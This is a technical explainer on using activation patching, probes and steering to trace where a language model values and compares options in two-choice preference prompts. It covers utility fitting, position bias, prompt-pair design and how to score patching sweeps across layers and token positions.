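# Where a language model compares the values of its options: tracing choice by layer and token position

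## What is being located, and how patching can find it

Activation patching is a method for finding out which internal states of a neural network bring about its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies one of its internal states into a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. Applied to a large language model, the kind of text-predicting network behind chat assistants, the method can help show how the model chooses between alternatives. Take this prompt:

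> Which task would you rather do, A or B?
> A: Write a poem about rain.
> B: Fix a bug in a short program.
> Answer with one letter.

Suppose the model outputs "A" when choosing between two tasks. It must have registered something about each task that makes one the better pick, compared the two, and turned the result into a letter. These steps happen in vectors spread over dozens of layers and a few dozen token positions, and the output doesn't show where each step happens.

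The two tasks are the *options*. An option is defined by its content, so "write a poem about rain" is the same option wherever it appears. Its *slot* is its place in the list, first or second, and its *label* is the letter beside it. If the poem is listed first, with the label "A", an output of "A" could result from the poem's content, a habit of choosing the first slot, or a bias towards the letter. If the tasks then swap places while the letters stay where they are, a model that chooses by content will answer "B".

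### Option value as a number fitted to choices

A single answer shows which option won but not by how much. Researchers therefore ask the model to choose between many pairs of options, repeating each pair many times, and fit one number to each option so that options with higher numbers win more often. That number is the *option value*, or utility. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), did this for 23 models and 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak." They sampled each comparison 20 times, ten in each order, which helps keep a bias towards one slot or letter from being mistaken for a preference. Covering every pair would have taken 124,750 comparisons, but their default procedure selects informative pairs and needs only about 9,000.

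The fit rests on a random-utility model. It treats the utility of an option as a fresh draw, at every choice, from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the option with the higher draw wins. The chance that x beats y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of 0 into 50% and a large positive gap into nearly 100%.

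This example uses invented counts and adds a third option, "reformat a spreadsheet". Every option has a variance of ½, so the denominator is 1. The poem beats the bug fix in 14 of 20 choices (70%, a gap of 0.52), and the bug fix beats the spreadsheet in 16 of 20 (80%, a gap of 0.84). If the spreadsheet's value is set to 0, the bug fix's is 0.84 and the poem's is 1.36. These values predict the result of a comparison that wasn't used to set them: the poem should beat the spreadsheet 91% of the time, or about 18 times in 20. If it does, three numbers account for the model's choices. If instead the spreadsheet beats the poem 18 times in 20, the choices form a cycle that no three numbers can reproduce. A real fit adjusts all the values at once to match all the choices as closely as possible. Only the gaps between values matter, since adding 5 to every value changes no prediction.

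For GPT-4o, utilities fitted in this way predicted 92.0% of the comparisons that Mazeika and colleagues held out from the fit, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences. The choices of capable models are therefore consistent enough to be worth tracing. The fit does not show that the network contains any quantity like μ, because a set of unrelated habits could also produce choices that fit a single scale.

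"Value" here means a number that summarizes a model's choices, and it does not imply anything about experience. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted such numbers to choices between tasks and stated that their experiments do not test consciousness or welfare.

### What each position in the prompt can reflect

A language model first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total is the *residual stream*. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at position i and layer l as

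h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The term m comes from a small network that works on one position at a time. The term a comes from *attention*, which mixes in vectors from other positions in the layer below. The word "poem" can affect later positions only through attention. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy example with three tokens, in which the last position, "please", takes 30.9% of its mixture from "refund", 44.0% from "order" and 25.1% from itself.

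The last token of the prompt is the *answer position*. The model uses this token's final-layer vector to compute a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The *logit difference* is the score for "A" minus the score for "B", and it shows shifts too small to change which letter the model chooses. Earlier positions include the *option tokens* that spell out each task, the *option boundary* (here the newline right after each task) and, in a chat model, the *end-of-turn token* that closes the user's message.

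In these models, each token position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The vectors over "Write a poem about rain" are therefore the same whether option B is a bug fix or a spreadsheet, so the model cannot compare the two options there. The tokens of the bug fix come after the poem and can reflect both tasks, and the answer position can reflect the whole prompt.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions with four options. Average accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came before the question and options and 54.54% when it came after them, although the answer position could attend to the passage in both cases. Models whose attention runs in both directions showed almost no gap (0.02 points). Copying the option-token states from the passage-first run into the passage-last run raised accuracy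 by 6.0 points. Blocking the option tokens from attending to the passage in the passage-first prompt lowered accuracy to 42.46%. In this task, the models relied on computation at the option tokens and could not fully make up for its absence later.

Repeating the prompt works around the restriction, since each option in the second copy can reflect everything in the first copy of the prompt. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tried this on seven commercial models and found significant gains in 47 of 70 tests and no significant losses. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were larger when the options came before the question. In the poem prompt the question comes first, so the option tokens can already reflect that the model is choosing between tasks.

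Attention at each layer reads the output of the layer below, so a change to the poem's tokens at layer 20 can reach later positions only from layer 21 up. A change at the final layer cannot reach them at all, so the option tokens can affect the choice only through earlier layers.

### Three hypotheses

These rules leave several arrangements open, of which three are worth stating in pure form:

1. The model values each option at that option's own tokens and compares the two values at the end of the prompt.
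2. The model compares the options while reading the second one, so that the outcome exists before the prompt ends.
3. The model only describes the options at their tokens, and both values and compares them at the end.

Gilg and colleagues illustrate the difference between valuing and describing with ice cream, which a model may represent as good (valuing) or as cold (describing). A description of the poem task might include that it is short, creative and about weather. Under hypothesis 3, nothing at those tokens yet marks the task as favourable.

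Suppose two prompts share option B, a bug fix, but differ in option A, which is a poem in one and a spreadsheet in the other. All three hypotheses predict that copying the early-layer states over A's tokens from one run to the other will change the answer, because nothing else in the prompt specifies what A is. A large effect there therefore can't distinguish between them. Patching B's tokens is more informative because their text is identical in both prompts. If hypothesis 2 is right, their states still differ because they hold the result of comparing B with A, and copying them across should change the answer. Hypotheses 1 and 3 predict little effect. Even a clear effect would leave some doubt about hypothesis 2, because attention might have copied A's description to B's tokens on its way to the end of the prompt, without comparing the options.

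Separating hypothesis 1 from hypothesis 3 is harder. In both, information leaves the option tokens and comes together at the end, and they differ only in whether that information is already a value when it leaves. To separate them, an experiment has to change an option's value while barely changing its description, or find a value signal at the option tokens and alter only that signal. A model could also split the computation between these positions, and two models could differ.

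Results on multiple-choice questions weakly suggest that models compare options early. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on four-option questions. In the middle layers, they could read off which option was correct at the newline after the last option, before the model had processed the words that call for an answer. However, identifying the correct option is different from preferring one, and a comparison finished at that newline could have started anywhere in the last option or on the newline itself.

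Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured how the vectors at different positions vary together in 14 open-weight models. Structure linking the options to one another and to the context appeared in the late layers, after a compressed middle stage. Late layers process the option tokens as well as the tokens at the end of the prompt, so the finding is as compatible with hypothesis 2 as with the others.

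It is also unclear why a model would value an option early, when its immediate task at each token is to predict the next one. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for early states that help later predictions. In "pre-caching", the model computes features for later use even if they are irrelevant to the present token. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the present token happen to help with later ones too. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that pre-cached features in Gemma 2 contributed less to predicting future tokens than features with a direct use, which favours breadcrumbs. If the same holds in choice prompts, the poem's tokens mostly carry whatever helps to continue a sentence about a poem. This supports hypothesis 3 only slightly, because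 the test covered only ordinary text and predictions at most five tokens ahead.

### Probes, steering and patching

A *probe* is a simple model trained to predict some quantity from a language model's internal states. A linear probe for option value computes w·h + b, where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and the probe learns w and b. The vector w is called the *value direction* because moving h along it raises the predicted value. Mazeika and colleagues trained such probes on Llama models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to chance for the smallest model and approached that of the fitted utilities as size grew. A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which values. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check for this, which is to give words random labels and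 see how well a probe learns them.

A probe that passes this check shows that a signal is readable, but not that the model uses it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, note that a representation may contain information by coincidence, without the model using it. In the final layer, for example, a probe might read the poem's value perfectly from the poem's tokens, even though the architecture prevents anything there from affecting the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, probes could read the count accurately from final-layer object tokens, which had no influence on the output, but could barely read it from middle-layer object tokens, which did. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a probe for true and false statements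 in a language model and found that the features best aligned with the probe's direction need not be the ones behind the model's behaviour.

*Steering* tests whether a direction influences the choice by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream during a run. For example, h becomes h + c·w at the poem's tokens. If the logit difference moves towards "A" as c grows, and a random direction of the same length does not change it, then the value direction can affect the choice. This does not show that it normally does, because a large c may create a state that no real prompt would produce, and the model may respond to that state differently from how it ordinarily works. Researchers can also remove the direction and measure how much behaviour changes.

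*Activation patching* inserts only states that the model has produced. The run that supplies the state is the *donor*, and the run that receives it is the *recipient*. For example, the recipient could be the poem prompt, which the model answers "A", and the donor could be the same prompt with the tasks exchanged, which it answers "B". Together they form a *swapped pair*. The researcher saves the donor's residual stream at one layer and one position, such as the end-of-turn token, then runs the recipient with that vector in place of its own, and the later layers compute from it. If the answer changes from "A" to "B", the copied state carried something that decides between them. Repeating this across layers and positions gives a map of how much each patch shifts the logit difference, usually rescaled by the gap between the two unpatched runs. A position's *causal window* is the range of layers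 in which changing the state at that position changes the choice.

The method came to language models from the statistics of cause and effect. A drug may act on a patient directly, and also indirectly by causing headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated single neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin, between the prompt and the model's output. In their worked example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt, set one component to the value it takes for "man", and measured how much the balance between "she" and "he" changed.

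Two years later, Meng and colleagues applied the idea to every layer and token position in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added random noise to the subject of a factual prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and then restored one clean state at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected. They interpreted these results to mean that the middle layers recall the fact at the subject and attention later copies it to the end. Hypothesis 1 proposes the same process for a value instead of a fact, but a choice also needs a step where two values are brought together.

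Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds states that deal with the landmark, while patching between the Colosseum sentence and its Italian version finds states that deal with the language. Replacing the poem with a spreadsheet changes the option's value, but also its topic, its wording and perhaps its length in tokens, so a patch that flips the answer may have carried any of these.

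## Prompt pairs that isolate an option's value

Some prompt pairs make a smaller change than replacing the poem with a spreadsheet, and each exposes a different part of the computation. Two pairs that reverse the same answer can still point to different tokens. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) showed this with questions about where objects are.

Song and colleagues showed or described three coloured shapes in a line, then asked, for example, whether the blue square is left or right of the green triangle. Two changes to the prompt reverse the correct answer. In a location swap, the square and the triangle trade places and the question stays the same. In a role reversal, the scene stays the same and the question becomes whether the triangle is left or right of the square. They tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters that accept images and text, and the text-only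 models these are built on. They copied states from the run on the original prompt into the run on the altered one and counted how often the original answer came back.

With location swaps, patching worked at the scene in early to middle layers, at the object names in the question in middle layers, and at the last token in late layers. When the scene was a written description, patching the object names in it restored the original answer in up to about 95% of cases in the image-and-text models and 73% in the text-only models. With role reversals, patching worked at the question's object names and at the last token, but almost never at the scene.

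The architecture guarantees that last result. The scene comes before the question, so its states are identical in both prompts and copying them changes nothing. A map made only from role reversals would therefore show no effect at the scene, even though the model needs the scene to answer. A choice prompt allows the same contrast. If the question comes after the tasks, changing "rather do" to "rather avoid" should reverse the answer without changing any state at the option tokens.

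### Five kinds of pair

In the table below, the recipient is always the original prompt, which lists the poem as A and the bug fix as B. The model answers "A" to this prompt. The table assumes that the model chooses by content.

| Change | Donor prompt | Content | Slot of each option | Labels | Winner and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order | A: bug fix; B: poem | same | exchanged | same | poem, now second: "B" |
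| Replace one option | A: spreadsheet; B: bug fix | one option new | same | same | bug fix, second: "B" |
| Alter one attribute | A: poem, after a day's wait; B: bug fix | one detail new | same | same | bug fix, second, if the wait matters enough: "B" |
| Rename the labels | X: poem; Y: bug fix | same | same | new | poem, first: "X" |
| Replace both options | A: translate a menu; B: plan a garden | both new | not comparable | same | garden plan, second: "B" |

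Swapping the order of the two tasks leaves their text unchanged, so topic and wording can't explain a difference between the runs. However, a swapped pair can't reveal states that represent only the fact that the model has to choose, because both prompts share them. It also gives little information about how much more the model values the task it prefers, because the gap in value is the same size in both prompts.

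Replacing one option can change the size of that gap. With the invented values from earlier (poem 1.36, bug fix 0.84, spreadsheet 0), replacing the poem with the spreadsheet changes the first option's lead from +0.52 to −0.84. A researcher can try many replacements and check whether the effect of a patch grows with the change in value. The topic and wording change too, so this design needs a control in which the replacement has the same fitted value as the original, such as a limerick with a value of 1.36. The original and control prompts should then produce about the same logit difference. If copying states between their runs changes that difference, the patch has affected the model in some way unrelated to value.

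A narrower change alters one attribute of an option. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), small open-weight models could answer a question alone or ask an expert for a stated penalty in points. One kind of prompt pair changes the size of the penalty. Another restates the penalty as a wait, which changes the wording but not the expected score. The behavioural results are a reason for caution with both. A penalty of 1.5 points, at which every request loses points, lowered asking by at most 2.1 percentage points, and when an attribute barely changes the choice, a patch has little effect to recover. Stating the penalty as a wait raised asking by 4.9 percentage points in Gemma-4-E4B-it and lowered it by 2.6 in Qwen3-4B. A rewording that should be neutral can therefore change an option's value to the model, so researchers need to measure the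 reworded option's value instead of assuming it.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like these for exploring what each component tracks. They recommend confirming a finished explanation with a wide range of prompts that vary everything it covers.

### What a patch at the end of the prompt should do

Take a swapped pair in which the model prefers the poem in both orders, so that the recipient's answer is "A" and the donor's is "B". The effect of copying the donor's end-of-turn state into the recipient depends on what that state codes:

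- If it codes the content ("the poem"), later layers find the poem beside A, and the answer stays "A".
- If it codes the slot ("the second one"), the answer becomes "B".
- If it codes the label ("B"), the answer also becomes "B".

A flip therefore means that the model picks the lower-valued task, and it shows that the state doesn't code only the content. The absence of a flip is harder to interpret, because the state might code the content or nothing relevant, or later layers might no longer use that position.

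These predictions fail if the model picks the first slot in both orders. Donor and recipient then both answer "A", so only copying a code for content, not one for slot or label, could change the answer. Mixing such pairs with pairs where the model picks the same option in both orders would make the result harder to interpret.

A swapped pair can't separate slot from label, because the winner's slot and label change together. Renaming the labels changes the winner's label but not its slot. The next table gives the expected answer after patching the original prompt with each kind of donor.

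| Donor | Donor's answer | If the state codes content | If it codes slot | If it codes label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | "B" | "A" | "B" | "B" |
| One option replaced, or one attribute altered | "B" | "B" | "B" | "B" |
| Labels renamed | "X" | "A" | "A" | "X" |
| Both options replaced | "B" | probably "A", as the donor's winner is absent | "B" | "B" |
| Order swapped and labels renamed | "Y" | "A" | "B" | "Y" |

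For the pair in the last row, each code would produce a different answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations in language models, includes pairs of this kind. One prompt states that salmon meat is pink, asks for its colour, and offers A gray, B black, C white and D pink. The altered version offers E gray, Z black, F pink and L white. If the state copied from the altered prompt codes the third slot, the original prompt should now produce "C". If it codes the label, the output should be "F", which the original prompt doesn't offer. If it codes only "pink", the answer should stay "D". In many layers of Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues could separate a slot signal from a label signal.

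Replacing both options with unrelated tasks tests whether a signal depends on the donor's tasks being present. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues found a flip rate of 84% with an order swap alone, about 75% when the labels were also renamed, and about 31% when the tasks were also replaced with unrelated ones.

"Slot" in the table covers two possibilities. The state might contain the choice ("the second one"), or it might contain a value for each slot, not yet compared. Both predict "B". Donors with unrelated tasks and different value gaps could help distinguish them. If the state contains the two values, a donor with a gap of 1.4 should move the logit difference further than a donor with a gap of 0.2. If it contains only the choice, both donors should move it by about the same amount. However, a state that contains the choice and a level of confidence would look the same in this test as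 one that contains two values.

### Position bias, and why both orders are needed

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose the option in a particular position, whatever that option is, and it can persist when the labels change. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested a Qwen model that picked the best image from a small set. When opaque two-character codes replaced the letter labels, the model still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected from uniform choice. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from long lists of candidates favoured early ones, and they showed a similar bias when the numbering ran backwards.

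The size and direction of order bias vary widely. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of comparisons in one study and 8.5% in another. The model favoured the second statement in the first study and showed almost no overall lean in the other. Repeating identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, so chance variation explains only a small part of those changes. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order decided about 42% of items in a set of recorded runs where language models chose between texts.

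Accuracy measured with a single order can mislead. Song and colleagues found that the Vicuna language models scored 50% on synthetic scenes by nearly always answering "left" or "above". The models scored 0% when they had to answer correctly both before and after a reversal to get credit.

Fitting option values across many pairs doesn't require every pair in both orders. *DIAL* (2026) fits a score s to each item and an order effect b to each model, so that the log-odds of item i beating item j, when i comes first, are

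s(i) − s(j) + b

Suppose a model sees the poem before the bug fix, the bug fix before the spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet before the poem. Adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves 3b, so the bias can be recovered even though no pair appeared in both orders. But this is only the average bias. A patching experiment also requires knowing whether the model's choice in a particular pair changes with order. Gilg and colleagues randomized the order of each pair when fitting values, but ran every pair in both orders when steering the model.

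Averaging over both orders, without an order effect in the fit, has a cost. *OSCAR* (2026) works it out for a judge whose log-odds of choosing the first item are γd + β, where d is the first item's lead in quality, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality and β is its position effect. If most comparisons are close and the fit leaves out β, the estimated sensitivity is roughly

γ(1 − D²), with D = tanh(β/2)

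D is the judge's net preference for the first slot when the two items are equally good. With β = 1, the judge picks the first of two equal items 73% of the time, D is 0.46, and the estimate falls to 79% of the true sensitivity. With β = 4, the estimate is 8% of the true sensitivity by exact calculation. A strongly biased model can therefore look almost indifferent between the options even though it distinguishes them well.

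Mazeika and colleagues interpret the bias differently. They suggest that a model with no preference, when forced to choose, may always give a default answer, such as "A". Averaging over both orders turns that default into a 50–50 split, and in their data this averaging made utilities fit much better across a wide range of models. Under both accounts, order should matter most when the options are close in value. A constant push towards one slot decides the choice only when the difference in value is small, and a default answer appears only when there is little or no difference. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, likewise reports that position bias is strongest when the gap in quality is small.

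Pairs whose choice changes with order are therefore likely to be near-ties, and discarding them leaves the easy choices. Song and colleagues kept only pairs in which both runs favoured their correct answers by a clear enough margin, and they state that their maps describe how models make correct judgements. In *When the Judge Acts*, requiring the same choice in all four orders kept only 27.5% of four-image sets. The judge's gain over random choice was 0.127 on those sets, compared with 0.061 when its choices from the four orders were combined by vote.

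A patching map made only from stable pairs may be accurate for a choice between a task the model strongly likes and one it strongly dislikes. It doesn't show how the model chooses between options it values almost equally, or how a tendency to choose the first slot overrides a weak preference. It would be better to patch the unstable pairs too and report them separately, since the predictions for them are reversed.

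### Copying the states of the option tokens

The final tokens of the two prompts in a swapped pair line up by position, but a researcher has to decide how to match the donor's option tokens to the recipient's. *Position-matched copying* takes states from the same slot, so the states for the donor's bug fix, listed first, overwrite those for the recipient's poem, also listed first. *Content-matched copying* takes states from the same option, so the states for the donor's poem, listed second, overwrite those for the recipient's poem, listed first.

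Suppose option-token states carry only an option's content, including any value attached to it. Position-matched copying of both options, early enough in the network, should then change the answer from "A" to "B", because it gives the recipient the donor's option order. Content-matched copying should have no effect, because it replaces each option's states with states that carry the same content. If content-matched copying does change the answer, the states also carry something about the slot, the label or the rest of the list.

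Wong and colleagues ran both comparisons on four-option questions. They swapped the correct option's text with another option's, left the labels in place, and copied the states at the newlines after those two options. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the score of the original answer letter, and 0 means it had no effect. Position-matched copying of the whole vector scored 0.910 in Qwen3-8B but only 0.178 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Content-matched copying scored 0.713 in Qwen and 0.702 in Llama. The option text was the same on both sides of the content-matched copy, so the newline states must have carried more than content. Wong and colleagues suggest that position-matched copying did poorly in Llama because the new vector was inconsistent with the surrounding context. Only the newline state changed, and later tokens could still attend to the old option's words.

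Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a mechanism that could produce such a result. They had tulu-13b, a fine-tuned Llama model, classify movie reviews by choosing between the options "Positive" and "Negative", which were labeled with letters. Two prompts assigned the letters in opposite order. The word ending "ative" and the whitespace after it are the same in both prompts, yet copying the model's states at those positions from one prompt to the other switched the answer almost completely. In that task, the model had stored the letter together with the option at the option's last tokens. A content-matched copy of the poem could likewise carry the label "B" with it.

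"Write a poem about rain" and "Fix a bug in a short program" may differ in token count, so the third token of one may line up with an unrelated word in the other, and swapping them can shift every later token. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) avoids this with 145 pairs of factual prompts matched for length, using each prompt as both donor and recipient. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), written for models that score text, cuts the donor's states to the recipient's length and copies them along the shared prefix. This suits two completions of one prompt, but swapped tasks can differ from their first word. Wong and colleagues copied only the states at the newline after each option, which avoids the problem but leaves the states at the option's own words unchanged.

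The effect of moving a state from one slot to another also depends on how the model encodes position. Many current models use *rotary position encoding*, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an amount that depends on their positions. Each layer applies the rotation anew, and it isn't stored in the residual stream, so later layers process a copied state as belonging to its new position. In older designs that add a position vector at the start, the copied state would carry information about its old position. Feng and Steinhardt used the rotary scheme to exchange the apparent positions of two people's names in LLaMA-30B without altering the states, and the answers barely changed. Even with rotary encoding, though, earlier layers may already have encoded the slot in the state. Wong and colleagues found that states at the label tokens cluster by their place in the list.

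The remaining problem is that the second option's states can already reflect the first option. In a simple colour-matching task, Wong and colleagues found that states at an option's label differed according to whether the previous option had been correct. The states of a poem read after a bug fix may therefore contain information about the bug fix, or even the result of comparing the two. Copying those states into the first slot could put the result of a comparison where the model could not yet have made one. States from the first slot don't have this problem, so replacing the first option is a cleaner test than swapping the two.

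Patching the first option's states also changes the second option's states, because the second option's tokens attend to the first in later layers. Feng and Steinhardt prevented this by freezing the later states in the context at their original values. The same step would help test whether a model compares the options while reading the second one. A researcher would patch the poem's states, hold the bug fix's states fixed, and check whether the answer still changes. If it does, information about the poem reached the end of the prompt without passing through the bug fix's tokens. If the answer no longer changes, the information passes through those tokens, though they might only be relaying a description of the poem.

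## Measuring and reading a sweep over layers and positions

One patch tests one state. A *sweep* repeats the test across many layers and positions. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the usual procedure, which for a pair of choice prompts runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Run it on the recipient prompt and record the scores for "A" and "B".
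3. Run the recipient again, but at one layer and one position replace its vector with the donor's. The later layers compute from the replacement.
4. Record the new scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and position of interest, and then for every pair of prompts.

Each pair yields a grid with one number per layer and position. Prompts differ in length, so researchers line up positions by role, such as "last token of the first option", instead of by number before averaging the grids. With 32 layers and 40 tokens, a full sweep takes 1,280 patched runs per pair, so researchers often test only some of the layers and positions.

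Two checks catch most programming errors. Copying the recipient's own state into itself should change nothing. If the prompts have the same length, copying the donor's states at every position of one layer should reproduce the donor's output exactly, because in most models the later layers compute only from those states.

### Scoring a patch

A positive logit difference (LD) means that the model answers "A". The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the patch changes the recipient's answer to the donor's. The *normalised effect* expresses the shift in the logit difference as a fraction of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

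effect = (LD patched − LD recipient) / (LD donor − LD recipient)

If the recipient's logit difference is +2.0, the donor's is −1.5 and the patched run's is −0.8, the effect is (−0.8 − 2.0) / (−1.5 − 2.0) = 0.8. The patch moves the logit difference 80% of the way from the recipient's value to the donor's and flips the answer from "A" to "B".

In this pair the answer flips once the effect passes 2.0/3.5, or 0.57. A patch that leaves the logit difference at +0.2 has an effect of 0.51 and doesn't count as a flip. If the recipient had started at +0.3 and the donor at −3.2, an effect of 0.09 would have been enough. The flip rate therefore depends on how far the recipient's logit difference starts from zero, and it can be high for near-ties even when a patch has little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a yes-or-no measure can miss states that contribute without crossing the threshold, or attribute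 the whole effect to the one that happens to cross it. They suggest computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree.

A flip-rate map can miss positions that hold the options' values. Suppose that, in a swapped pair, the recipient's first option tokens hold the poem's value (1.36) and its second option tokens hold the bug fix's value (0.84), while the donor holds them in the reverse order. Suppose also that the logit difference is proportional to the gap between the first and second values, which is +0.52 in the recipient and −0.52 in the donor. Copying the donor's states into the first slot alone puts 0.84 in both slots, so the options are tied and the effect is 0.5. Copying into the second slot alone also gives 0.5, and copying into both gives 1. Single-slot patches might therefore flip few answers even though the two slots together hold all the information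 used in the comparison. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) reports that, in a test of lexical conflict in Gemma-2-2B, patching three positions at once recovered more in the middle layers than patching any one or two of them.

However, an effect near 0.5 can also come from damage. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patch that disrupts the model tends to even out the scores of the competing answers. In the first example, a patch that brings the logit difference to 0 has an effect of 0.57, even if it carries over nothing about the donor's preference. An effect of 0.9 is harder to explain as damage, because the model has to favour the donor's answer. Recording the two scores separately, along with the probability of all other tokens, helps to identify damage.

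With more than two options, a single logit difference leaves out some of the answers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) used two measures on four-option questions. The first was whether the patch made the correct answer's score the highest, and the second was the change in that score minus the average change across all four. With two options, the second measure equals half the change in the logit difference.

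Probabilities are a poorer measure because the same change in logit difference can change them by very different amounts. If "A" and "B" are the only likely answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to +1 adds 46 percentage points to the probability of "A", while raising it from +4 to +6 adds about 1.5. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, by Zhang and Nanda, shows how this can hide a component. They studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Two attention heads make the model less likely to give the right name. In the altered prompts, that name already had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. As a result, the probability measure missed one of the two heads, while the logit difference detected both.

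*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that normalised effects can rise above 1 when a patch overshoots the donor's output, or fall below 0 when it pushes the model the opposite way. They also become erratic when the two unpatched runs give nearly the same output. If the recipient is at +0.2 and the donor at −0.1, a shift of 0.3 towards the donor counts as a complete transfer. Dividing the average shift by the average gap, instead of averaging the ratios, stops such pairs from dominating the map.

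Every pair allows two sweeps, since each prompt can be the donor. The results can differ because the influence of a state depends on what surrounds it. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by their effects in each direction. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered sentence exchanged the two names, and 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. Exchanging the names resembles swapping two options, so the two directions may agree more for swapped pairs than for pairs with unrelated content, but this can only be confirmed by running both.

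### The map each hypothesis predicts

In the table below, the recipient and donor differ only in their first option. The recipient offers the poem and the bug fix, and the donor offers the spreadsheet and the bug fix. Any effect at a token position after the first option must therefore come from information about that option that has moved to the later position.

| Patched position | Model values each option at its tokens and compares at the end | Model compares while reading the second option | Model describes options at their tokens, then values and compares at the end |
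|---|---|---|---|
| First option's tokens | strong early, then fades | strong early, then fades | strong early, then fades |
| Second option's tokens | little effect at any layer | strong in middle layers | little effect at any layer |
| End of the prompt | none early, strong late | none early, strong late | none early, strong late |

If a plot shows positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top, a model that compares the options while reading should produce a staircase. The effect starts at the lower left, over the first option, passes through the second option in the middle layers, and reaches the end of the prompt at the upper right. The other two hypotheses predict that the effect jumps from the first option to the end, skipping the second. But a staircase could also appear if the second option's positions only relay a description of the first.

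An order swap is less useful here because it also changes the text of the second option, so early-layer patches at those tokens should have an effect under all three hypotheses.

The table gives the same predictions for early and late valuing, because copying a whole state moves an option's description and its value together.

### Why effects fade at one position and appear at another

Suppose the answer position reads the first option's tokens in layers 14, 16 and 18, and those three readings supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the eventual difference in output. Assume that the contributions simply add up and that no other position passes the information on. A patch at the option tokens can influence only readings that are still to come, while a patch at the answer position carries only what has already arrived:

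| Layer patched | Effect at the option tokens | Effect at the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or below | 1.0 | 0 |
| 14–15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16–17 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 18 or above | 0 | 1.0 |

The option tokens may hold the same information at layer 20 as at layer 10, but patching them at layer 20 has no effect because later layers no longer copy that information to later positions. Patching the answer position has no effect in the lower layers because its token is identical in both prompts, so donor and recipient have the same state there until information that differs arrives from earlier positions.

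The top layer of a causal window at the option tokens shows when later positions stop reading from those tokens. It doesn't show when the model computed the options' values. The model may have done that many layers earlier, or it may compute them only at the end of the prompt and never at the option tokens.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, observed this handover in a simple sentence task. They paired prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the right continuation is "linguist", with prompts that had a different subject, such as "actor". They patched 14 token positions across the layers of OLMo-2-13B. The patch worked at the subject in the early layers and at the final token in the late layers. They ran the same experiment on Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

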